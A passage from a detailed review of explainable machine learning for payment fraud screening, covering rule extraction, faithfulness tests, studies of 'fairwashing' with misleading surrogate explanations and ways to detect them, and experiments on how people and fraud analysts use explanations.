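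The loss arises partly from the way such networks combine uncertain values. MLLP multiplies them to represent "and". If two conditions each have a value of 0.7, their product is 0.49, which counts as false because it is below 0.5. But rounding the two values first turns both into 1, and the result is true. Bizzaro and Daniele avoid this by using the smaller value for "and" and the larger one for "or", a system called Gödel logic. In the same example, "and" then gives 0.7, which counts as true whether the rounding comes first or last. They apply a theorem showing that the order of rounding doesn't change the result for any formula built from "and", "or" and "not", provided no value is exactly 0.5.

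Their network can therefore be printed as rules without any change in its decisions. Its average F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. The gap was widest, at 0.16, on the task with the most classes, recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet. A bank that used the network would have the rules that make its decisions, rather than surrogate rules, and would know in advance how much accuracy it would lose.

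### Testing whether the rules give the right reasons

Even if the extracted rules matched the classifier on every output, they might not use the same facts. Bonasera and Carrizosa tried to measure this overlap directly for random forests by counting the trees that share at least one exact condition with the rules. Each forest had 500 trees, and each method could extract at most four rules. The table gives averages over 14 datasets.

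| Extraction method | Cases where rules and forest disagree | Trees sharing a condition with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 17.8% |
| Bonasera and Carrizosa | 10.7% | 35.5% |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 11.2% |

SIRUS matched the forest's outputs most closely, but its rules shared conditions with the fewest trees. That count may understate the overlap because SIRUS restricts the thresholds it can use, and a rule that splits payments at €1,010 doesn't count as sharing a condition with a tree that splits them at €1,000. SIRUS scored highest on another measure, which compares the inputs in the rules with the forest's most important inputs.

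A more direct test is to change the inputs. For each alert, a validator can do two things:

1. Make one of the rule's conditions false and leave everything else alone. If the alert remains, the classifier didn't need that condition in this case.
2. Keep the rule's conditions and replace the other facts with values from other payments. If the alert disappears, the rule has left something out.

The surrogate rule in the two-payment file from the first section cites the destination, but the network relies on the hour, so the rule fails both tests. The bank could run the same tests on thousands of alerts and report how often its rules pass. Rabold and colleagues' method includes a similar test, since it learns from images in which the software has changed one relation.

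The results need careful interpretation because an alert can have more than one sufficient reason. If a network flags transfers at night and also flags all transfers above €10,000, moving a €12,000 midnight transfer to the daytime won't remove the alert, even though a rule about night transfers would be correct. To discover this, the validator has to change the hour and the amount together. Some changes also produce impossible payments, for example by doubling the amount without updating the sender's remaining balance. The classifier's response to these may reveal little about how it treats real payments.

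### Changing the inside of the model

A validator with access to the model's internals can also examine how it computes its answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) does this for three large networks that label new rows of a table by comparing them with rows whose labels are known, without further training. The networks were almost equally accurate on 49 datasets but reached their answers in different ways.

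Biloš and colleagues applied two simple descriptions to each of three networks, TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2. The best simple description of TabPFNv2 and Mitra was a weighted vote, in which each known row votes for its own label with a weight set by the network. The best for TabICLv2 was a comparison with class averages, in which a new row gets the label of the class with the nearest average representation.

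| Network | Its own accuracy | Weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

They called a description faithful if it passed four tests:

- its probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's;
- its accuracy was within three percentage points of the network's;
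- its labels agreed with the network's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where kappa discounts agreement expected by chance;
- it still held when they altered the network to preserve only the parts that the description names.

Kappa would reveal the problem with rare alerts. In the example of a million payments, the empty rule list has a kappa of zero, and the rules that miss half the alerts have a kappa of about 0.67, so both would fail.

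To test the weighted vote in TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues gave every known row the same weight at the layer where the vote takes place. Accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent, which is no better than always choosing the most common label. The network's accuracy evidently depends on the unequal weights, although later layers may also contribute when there are many classes.

The description of TabPFNv2 passed all four tests on 40 of the 49 datasets, and the description of TabICLv2 passed them on 43. Biloš and colleagues say that Mitra's description failed because its average accuracy was 4.5 points below the network's. But the table shows a larger gap, 5.0 points, for TabPFNv2, so its description probably passed on 40 datasets because the large gaps were confined to a few of the other nine.

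These descriptions are not if-then rules, and the study didn't test ILP, but its method could be adapted to test surrogate rules. If a rule cites payments to reported accounts, a validator could locate the part of the network that carries this information, disable it, and check whether the alerts disappear. A bank that bought its model without access to the internals can't do this and would have to change the inputs instead.

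The study also suggests a different sort of explanation. If a bank screened payments with a network like TabPFNv2, the most accurate explanation for an alert might be a list of the past frauds that counted most in the vote. A rule about the payment's amount or destination could match the network's output without identifying those frauds.

### The dispute over surrogate rules

Researchers who defend surrogate rules mostly present them as useful summaries. Ramon and colleagues argue that a summary of the whole classifier can reveal that it has learned a wrong pattern or a social bias, and can suggest new hypotheses. Lal and Mithal want rules for investigating a network's errors. Biloš and colleagues used their descriptions to predict which changes to the data would make each network fail, though they don't claim that the descriptions capture what the networks compute internally. A surrogate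 can be useful for all these purposes without giving the correct reason for every alert, because its users can check what it suggests against the classifier.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects this approach for decisions with serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't match a complicated model in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader can't tell which. She recommends making the decision with a model that people can understand.

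NN2Rules is a partial exception to her first argument, since its full rule list agrees with the network on every input. But the list has 12,802 rules for a network of nine hidden units, so it hardly gives a bank a readable alternative.

Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful columns of data. Ramon and colleagues report results from a dating site that appear to support Rudin, but their figures are inconsistent. A classifier that used all the inputs predicted users' gender with 82.71 per cent accuracy, while small sets of rules were between 87.94 and 99.63 per cent accurate. Ramon and colleagues conclude that this classifier didn't need surrogate rules, because a simple model would have been better. However, rules that are 99.63 per cent accurate can agree with an 82.71 per cent accurate classifier in at most 83.08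 per cent of cases, and the reported fidelity is 93.12 per cent.

The fraud data discussed earlier are evidence against Rudin's view on this point because, at the same false alarm rate, LightGBM caught considerably more of the fraud in Feedzai's real transactions than any of the learned rule sets. A longer rule list or a better learner might narrow the gap, but a bank that switched to those rules would let through more fraud, and its customers would bear some of the cost.

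Rudin suggests calling surrogate models summaries of predictions instead of explanations. A bank that keeps its classifier could follow this advice by giving validators a rule with its counts, such as "this rule matches 650 of the 1,300 alerts and 40 other payments". It would also avoid printing the rule beside a single alert as the reason for that alert.

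## Experiments that build misleading rule explanations

The researchers in the previous section were trying to extract accurate rules, but a bank under investigation might prefer rules that make its classifier look good. In experiments since 2019, researchers have produced rules that agree with an unfair classifier on about 90 per cent of cases but appear less than half as unfair. An auditor who has only the rules and their fidelity is unlikely to notice that the classifier is more unfair than the rules suggest. None of the experiments used ILP or tested payment screening, but several used if-then rules like those ILP produces.

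### Why one classifier has many sets of rules

If surrogate rules have to agree with a classifier on 95 per cent of payments, whoever extracts them can choose which 5 per cent to get wrong. Two such sets of rules can disagree on up to 10 per cent of payments. Facts about customers also overlap, so one condition can often replace another with little loss of fidelity.

Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, counted alternatives to the best rule list for a small problem. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a computer tries in order, stopping at the first that applies. The task was to predict which offenders in a Florida dataset, known as COMPAS, would reoffend within two years. They found 23,354 lists of at most three rules whose accuracy was within 15 percentage points of the best list's. Some lists within one point of the best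 still predicted differently from it for 11 per cent of the people, and for 29 per cent, at least one of these lists differed from the best.

In one pair of lists, the first uses past offences and the current charge, and the second also uses sex and age. They are 62.5 and 60.9 per cent accurate, respectively, but disagree about almost a third of the people. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, found that similarly accurate rule sets for the same data varied widely in how evenly they treated people of different races and genders. A Rashomon set is a collection of nearly equally good models. Some of theirs contained up to 100 million rule sets, so they developed sampling methods because listing every one can take too long.

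These rules predicted what people actually did. If a firm replaces the true outcomes with its classifier's outputs, the same search produces surrogate rules, and the firm can publish whichever set it likes.

### How LaundryML finds flattering rules

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program called LaundryML to show how easily a firm could do this. They imagined a group of people who complain about a classifier's decisions and demand an explanation. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people who receive a given prediction. LaundryML looks for rule lists with a low value of

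(1 − β) × disagreement with the classifier + β × gap + λ × number of rules

A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists. The method has four steps:

1. It runs the classifier on the complainants' records and uses the outputs as labels.
2. It finds the rule list with the lowest score.
3. It bans one condition from that list and searches again, does the same for the other conditions, and then continues from the next-best list until it has 50.
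4. From all the lists it has found, it keeps those whose gap is at most half the classifier's and picks the one with the highest fidelity.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on random forests, using 12 combinations of β and λ for each dataset.

| Data | Forest's gap | Gap of the chosen rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (who earns over $50,000), by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS (who will reoffend), by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

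They then ran FairML, a tool that ranks a model's inputs by importance. On the Adult data, gender was the second most important input to the forest but the least important to the chosen rules. On the COMPAS data, race ranked fifth for the forest and thirteenth for the rules. An auditor who ran such a tool on the rules instead of the forest would underestimate how important gender and race were to the forest.

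The COMPAS result is weak because the rules disagree with the forest about one person in four, and an auditor could reasonably reject them for that alone. The Adult result is stronger, but a rule that predicted a low income for everybody would have no gap and still agree with the forest about most people. The empty rule list from the first section has the same flaw, since it treats every group identically.

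LaundryML can also tailor an explanation to one person by using only the records most similar to hers. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on the Adult data for 2,634 women whom the forest had predicted to have low incomes. With β at 0.9, they found rules for every woman that gave the same prediction as the forest and had no gap. This result is modest because the method requires agreement only on the woman's own case, so a rule that predicted a low income for everyone similar to her would also qualify.

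### New cases and other classifiers

An auditor might try to expose tailored rules by testing them on people the firm didn't know about. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets and four types of classifier. Most of their main results are for logistic regression surrogates, but they also tested rule lists and decision trees.

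Each surrogate first had to be less than half as unfair as the classifier. Fidelity stayed above 92 per cent on the Adult data, 96 per cent on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 81 per cent on COMPAS and 90 per cent on Taiwanese credit card data. The classifiers' unfairness on the credit card data was only about three percentage points, so there was little to conceal. The surrogates were about as faithful and looked about as fair on people outside the complaining group as on people within it. Testing on a second group would therefore expose only the few surrogates whose fidelity dropped sharply.

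Surrogates built for one classifier often worked for others too. In one example, a surrogate agreed with a neural network in 95 per cent of cases and with three other classifiers in 93 to 95 per cent. The firm could then replace its classifier and keep the same misleading explanation. But this example involved hardly any deception, because the surrogate had to keep the difference between men's and women's false-positive rates to at most 0.05, and the network's own difference was only about 0.06. Other surrogates did not transfer at all under the limits Aïvodji and colleagues set.

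### Misleading rules and trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading rules change people's trust in a model. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant should count in a bail decision. The students most often rejected race and gender and most often chose past time in jail and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not the other two facts, along with three sets of rules that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model, which also consisted of rules, or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

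| What the students saw | Race and gender | Past jail and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model itself | included | left out | – | 9.1% |
| first imitation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| second imitation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| third imitation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the difference, although the students were warned that the explanations showed only correlations. Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

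Lakkaraju and Bastani built the imitations without race and gender by removing these facts from the conditions the rules could use. An ILP user could do the same by deleting a predicate from the language bias. An employee might do this innocently, perhaps because the bank's policy forbids using race, and still produce rules that hide the classifier's use of race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that rules can mislead even with perfect fidelity, as in the two-payment file from the first section. In their proof, two columns always contain the same number. The model uses the forbidden column, while the rules use the permitted one.

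### A hypothetical screening example

Suppose a bank's network doesn't receive customers' nationality but does receive the language setting of their banking app. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that all the foreign customers, and nobody else, have set the app to a foreign language. The network flags their payments to new payees above €500. For everyone else, it flags payments to new payees only above €2,000. The bank publishes one surrogate rule:

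`alert(X) ← new_payee(X), over_2000(X)`

| | Foreign customers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| New payee, above €2,000 | 100 | 900 |
| New payee, €500 to €2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Network's alerts | 300 (3%) | 900 (1%) |
| Payments the published rule flags | 100 (1%) | 900 (1%) |

The network is three times as likely to flag a foreign customer's payment as another customer's, but the published rule flags both groups equally. The rule disagrees with the network on only 200 of the 100,000 payments, so its fidelity is 99.8 per cent. The bank wouldn't need LaundryML to find this rule. If somebody left the app language out of the language bias, an ILP system that minimised errors could choose it, because a €500 threshold would cause 1,800 errors instead of 200.

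A foreign customer whose €800 payment raised an alert would notice that the published rule doesn't cover it. The bank could tell her separately that the system flags payments above €500 to new payees. This is true for customers like her, but she would have no way of knowing that most people can send €800 without an alert.

### Comparing fidelity between groups

In this example, plain fidelity is 98 per cent for foreign customers and 100 per cent for the others, a difference unlikely to alarm an auditor. The gap is much clearer in the share of alerts that the rule reproduces, which is 33 per cent for foreign customers and 100 per cent for everyone else.

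FRAUD-Detect, which Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Washing The Unwashable*, makes this kind of comparison. For each group, it calculates the share of the classifier's positive predictions that the surrogate reproduces (T) and the share of its negative predictions that the surrogate turns into positive ones (F). It combines the differences between the groups into one number and reports manipulation if it exceeds a threshold. The auditor doesn't need access to the classifier if complainants supply their data and the decisions they received, but must know each person's group.

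The threshold is hard to set because an honest surrogate can also make a classifier look fairer. If the classifier flags a share p of a group, the surrogate flags Tp + F(1 − p), which equals F + (T − F)p. When T and F are the same for both groups, it follows that

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × classifier's gap

A surrogate built with no intent to mislead would still reduce the bank's apparent gap in alert rates from 2 percentage points to 1.6 if it reproduced 80 per cent of alerts in both groups and added none. An auditor could avoid this distortion by comparing ratios, since the surrogate would still flag foreign customers three times as often as the other group.

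Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a firm that knows about the check and tries to evade it. On the COMPAS data, one classifier had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the firm could find a surrogate with no gap that passed the check. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107. That surrogate still hides half the classifier's gap, about as much as LaundryML's selection rule requires, though Shamsabadi and colleagues count the result as a success for their detector.

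### Searching for equally good surrogates

In their 2021 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If some look much fairer than the classifier, the firm had an opportunity to mislead. The range was wider on the Adult data than on COMPAS, where misleading surrogates were also harder to build.

Such searches are becoming more practical. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a method for approximating the set of all nearly optimal decision trees, and proves that a modified version would include every nearly optimal rule list up to a given depth. But a wide range shows only that a firm could have chosen a flattering surrogate, not that it did.

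For screening, the auditor would also need a better measure than overall fidelity. In the example, an empty rule list agrees with the network on 98.8 per cent of payments and has no gap between groups, so a search with a 98 per cent fidelity threshold would always find a "fair" surrogate. Requiring the rules to reproduce at least 95 per cent of alerts in each group would exclude both the empty list and the bank's published rule.

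### Testing the classifier directly

An auditor who can submit payments to the network could resubmit the €800 payment with only the app language changed and see the alert disappear. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites the view that a meaningful audit requires at least this kind of access, and notes that access to a model's internals is often unrealistic. Even being able to ask for different explanations may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students request rules for particular races or genders, and only one trusted the bail model.

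The auditor still has to think of testing the app language. A real network might also infer nationality from a dozen inputs, which the auditor would have to change together.

The bank could also change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a firm could add without changing its answers on the audited cases. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 customers each and the audited model flags nobody. If the auditor checks 400 people in the first group, the firm can later flag the other 600, which creates a gap of 60 percentage points. This is a worst case, in which the firm can change any unchecked decision. When Verma and colleagues restricted the firm to ordinary logistic regression and neural networks, it could add less unfairness. Larger audits reduced the amount further but didn't eliminate it.

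### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

A bank can give customers counterfactual explanations instead of surrogate rules, but a true counterfactual can still mislead. The bank in the example could tell the foreign customer that a €450 payment would have gone through, without mentioning that the €800 payment would also have gone through if the app had been set to the local language.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking at three levels of access. They count a counterfactual as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the firm's own criterion, such as changing the fewest facts.

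| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Model, code, random seeds and stated criterion | Whether the explanations follow the stated procedure, but not whether the firm tried and hid others |
| Only some of these | Very little, because ordinary random variation can hide the selection |
| Only the explanations | Almost nothing, unless the claimed type of model could not have produced them |

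In experiments on the Adult data, the firm avoided any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data, an auditor with full access could detect the false claim within ten cases. When it claimed to change as few facts as possible, the auditor would find nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but in eight of the first 100, another counterfactual changed fewer facts.

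An auditor with less access can't tell whether the bank selected its explanations or got them by chance. Hinns and colleagues ran the same software with different random seeds, with and without the ban on sensitive facts. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the cherry-picked explanations produced under the ban changed fewer facts on average, which made them look better. They recommend fixing the seeds in advance and agreeing on common standards for explanations in sectors such as banking. Their results make counterfactuals a weaker alternative to surrogate rules than they first appear, unless somebody other than the bank decides which counterfactuals to report.

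### When the rules make the decision

If the bank in the example used its published rule to raise alerts, the €800 payment would go through, and the system really would flag both groups equally. When the rules decide the alerts, fidelity is no longer an issue, and a bank can't choose a flattering set to make its system look fairer than it is. But the choice between nearly equally good rules still matters. If rules for fraud vary as much as those Mata and colleagues found, many customers' alerts would depend on which set the bank happened to adopt, and an auditor should ask why it chose that one.

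The bank could still show the auditor one set of rules and run another. Re-running short rules takes little compute, so the auditor can check every logged payment instead of a sample and find any difference from the recorded alerts. This check removes most of the freedom that Verma and colleagues describe, provided the log is complete and the bank can't alter it. The auditor should also take the data for any fairness test directly from the log. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* points out that fairness scores depend on the sample, so a bank that chose the sample could make biased rules look fair.

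The bank can still cherry-pick by telling the customer about only one of several matching rules, but an auditor with the full rule set can check whether it left out an embarrassing one.

Finally, deciding rules can themselves contain the stand-in for nationality. For example, the definition of a harmless-sounding condition like `unusual_profile(X)` might depend on the app language. Re-running the rule would reproduce every alert without revealing this, so the auditor has to trace each predicate back to its underlying data. If a predicate depends on another model's score, like the merchant scores at the Eastern European bank, the auditor has to investigate that model too.

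## Studies of people who use rules and explanations

The checks described so far all need somebody who can read a rule and notice when it is wrong. Two sets of experiments have tested parts of this. In the first, volunteers studied rules that ILP systems had learned. They could often apply a short rule to new cases, but they did worse with overly complicated explanations than with none. In the second, professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments with and without an explanation of a model's score. The more realistic of two such studies found no evidence that the explanations improved their decisions. None of these experiments gave ILP rules to people reviewing payments, so they don't show how well an analyst would review an alert with an ILP rule beside it.

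### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than somebody who has only studied the training data.

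LightGBM meets the weak criterion, and ILP systems such as Aleph and Popper meet the strong one by printing rules. Only an experiment with people can show that a system meets the ultra-strong one. Muggleton and colleagues borrowed their method from school reading tests. A person briefly studies some rules and then answers questions about new cases, and the share of correct answers measures comprehension. Later trials define the effect of an explanation as a difference between two groups:

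effect = average score with the explanation − average score from examples alone

A negative effect means that the explanation did harm.

### Whether people can apply a learned rule

Muggleton and colleagues first studied what makes rules hard to follow. Their 78 participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all passed a course on Prolog, a programming language that uses logical rules. The students saw a family tree and the definitions of four relations, each under the meaningless name `p`. With the variables renamed, one definition began:

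`p(A,C) ← p1(A,B), p1(B,C)`

Two more rules made `p1(A,B)` true if A was B's father or mother, so `p1` meant "parent" and `p` meant "grandparent". The students answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether it held between two particular people, and tried to give it a meaningful name.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (out of 7) | Average score of students who named it wrongly |
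|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest relation. Its definition is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is Y's parent, or if X is the parent of one of Y's ancestors. A rule for tracing money through any number of accounts has the same form. Fewer than half the students could name the relation, and typical wrong answers, such as "related", were too general. An analyst who misread a laundering rule this way might think it covered every account with any link to a suspicious one. Wolfson and Acar assumed that a basic knowledge of logic programming is enough to read ∂ILP's rules, but these students had that knowledge and still often misunderstood a recursive definition.

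Familiar names such as `father` made the rules easier to understand than codes such as `q1`. Invented predicates helped much less. The invented predicate `p1` cuts the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but even this raised scores only in the most difficult condition, and that result was not quite statistically significant. Asking students to name a relation before they answered the questions didn't help.

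The arrangement of the rules may also matter. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people answered questions faster and more accurately with a set of independent rules than with an ordered list. The Eastern European bank's rules are ordered, so its analysts have to work out which earlier rules did not apply.

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion itself, using 43 students from the same university and an invented chemistry problem with the same logical structure as the grandparent relation. Twenty-two students saw the examples and tried to work out the rule that the ILP system Metagol had learned from them, but only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, not significantly different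 from 5.24.

The improvement is large, but it may be partly because students were more willing to answer. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would have earned 2.5 points on average. Students who scored 1.76 had presumably left questions blank or answered "don't know". The rules were also correct by design, so the test couldn't show whether students would have noticed a false one.

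### Explanations that do harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. One group learned only from feedback on which of two moves was right. The other group also received text and pictures based on rules from the ILP system MIPlain. For a win in two moves, the rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

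People who received explanations did significantly better than people who taught themselves when the rules were simple enough, but significantly worse when the rules were too complex. Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits.

The first limit concerns how many possible rules a learner has to search through. If everybody in a group can take in at most n rules, the limit is

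mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. Suppose analysts can take in one rule with three conditions, and the bank uses one template and four predicates. The limit is then 4⁴ = 256 possible rules. Two such rules come from 256² = 65,536 possible combinations, so the theory predicts that explaining both would make the analysts perform worse. The formula only counts predicates, so it can't reflect the advantage of familiar names that Muggleton and colleagues found.

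The second limit is the mental work of using a rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person must track at each step. They expect a rule to help only if using it takes less work than solving the problem from the basic facts of the game alone. MIPlain's rule saves work because a player can count pairs instead of imagining every possible reply. In screening, an analyst with a predicate for "received money from a reported account" could similarly avoid looking up each sender. An exact explanation, such as the full rule list from NN2Rules, may instead add to the analyst's work.

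### The order of teaching

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) asked whether people learn better when simpler ideas come first. Participants used a balance scale to put pictures of fruit in order of weight. In the easier task, they merged two rows already in order. In the harder one, they sorted a jumbled row, which people can do efficiently by merging shorter rows. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were closest to the average. About half learned merging first and the rest sorting first. About half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on ILP rules.

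People who learned merging first later sorted significantly better. The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

Ai and colleagues nevertheless believe that the explanations improved people's strategies. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, seven used a method resembling quicksort, an efficient sorting algorithm, at least once in training, and 13 did so in the final test. But the test had eight sorting questions and the training had four, so people had twice as many chances to use the method. The use of other sorting methods also rose in the groups without explanations. The effect of teaching order is better supported, and it suggests that a bank should teach its analysts what `pred1` means before showing them a rule that contains it.

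### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, experts wrote the templates that turned rules into plain English. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step. An ILP system learned a strategy for choosing the most informative first test to find a fault in an electrical circuit. Language models turned its rules into explanations, and language models also graded the results. The graders preferred these explanations to the experts' templates.

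The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 received no explanation, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by experts. All then answered questions about circuits and two similar problems: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three problems.

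In a later analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those with expert explanations did significantly better on circuits than either of the other groups. Ai and colleagues call this result exploratory, and they divided the participants in several ways, so it could easily be a chance finding. They suspect that the language models' explanations were too long for the difficulty of the task. The models they used were also much weaker than today's, and newer ones might write better explanations.

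The grading should worry any bank that follows the Wolfsberg Group's suggestion to have language models summarise the reasons for alerts. Some highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. A high grade from another model therefore didn't guarantee that an explanation was correct or predict whether people would learn from it.

### Fraud analysts with a score and an explanation

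In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model, a type of random forest, scored each purchase, and the analysts reviewed cases that were too uncertain for an automatic decision. In the first stage, they saw only the details and history of each payment. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six inputs that had contributed most, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. Three programs, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced these lists.

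| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

(Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the analysts always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.)

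The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. About half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, and with the score the analysts did hardly better than a coin toss. Explanations appeared to restore some of the lost accuracy, but no kind of explanation gave a statistically significant improvement over the score alone. Agreement among the analysts fell sharply when they saw the score, and was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone. However, the analysts had only about an eighth of the payments in common, which Jesus and colleagues concede may have been too few to measure agreement reliably.

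The three programs also gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed inputs, and even TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53 per cent. The reason an analyst wrote in the case file could therefore depend on which program the retailer used.

### Why the second study reached a different conclusion

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explanation programs. They thought the first study had differed from the analysts' real work in ways that could have affected its conclusions, so they made several changes:

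- They kept the real fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15 per cent, instead of raising it to about half.
- They let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- They measured lost revenue as well as accuracy.
- They used 500 payments in each condition.
- They added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random inputs and one listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

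The fraud rate matters because analysts who expect little fraud approve most payments, which lowers their accuracy much more when half the payments are fraudulent. Suppose the analysts studied by Jesus and colleagues had caught the same share of frauds and wrongly blocked the same share of genuine payments, but only 15 per cent of payments had been fraudulent. Their accuracy would have been about 77 per cent with data only, 72 per cent with the score, and 78 to 80 per cent with explanations. They would then have been more accurate with explanations than with data only, whereas in the study they were less accurate.

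Accuracy is still a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because approving every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time. The revenue measure weights mistakes differently. Wrongly blocking a $100 purchase counts as an $80 loss, for a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing $300 in later business. Missing a $100 fraud counts as a $300 loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues divide the total loss by what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions, counting $400 for each genuine $100 purchase. They based these weights partly on the analysts' judgement.

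| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per payment | Passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
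| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, although it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Most of the saved time came from passing on fewer payments, because each payment passed on counted as an extra ten minutes. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure further, and it slowed the analysts down. The fake explanations led to about the same results as the real ones.

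The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with real explanations. They were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and of 27 to 36 per cent with an explanation. A bank that only asked its analysts whether they liked the explanations would probably have concluded that the explanations worked.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Each condition had 500 payments, about 75 of them fraudulent, so the gap between catching 49 per cent of frauds with the score and 39 per cent with LIME is about eight payments. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually got better at ignoring explanations. But the three analysts were the retailer's entire available review team, so few experiments could come closer to its actual operations.

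### What the analysts wanted to check

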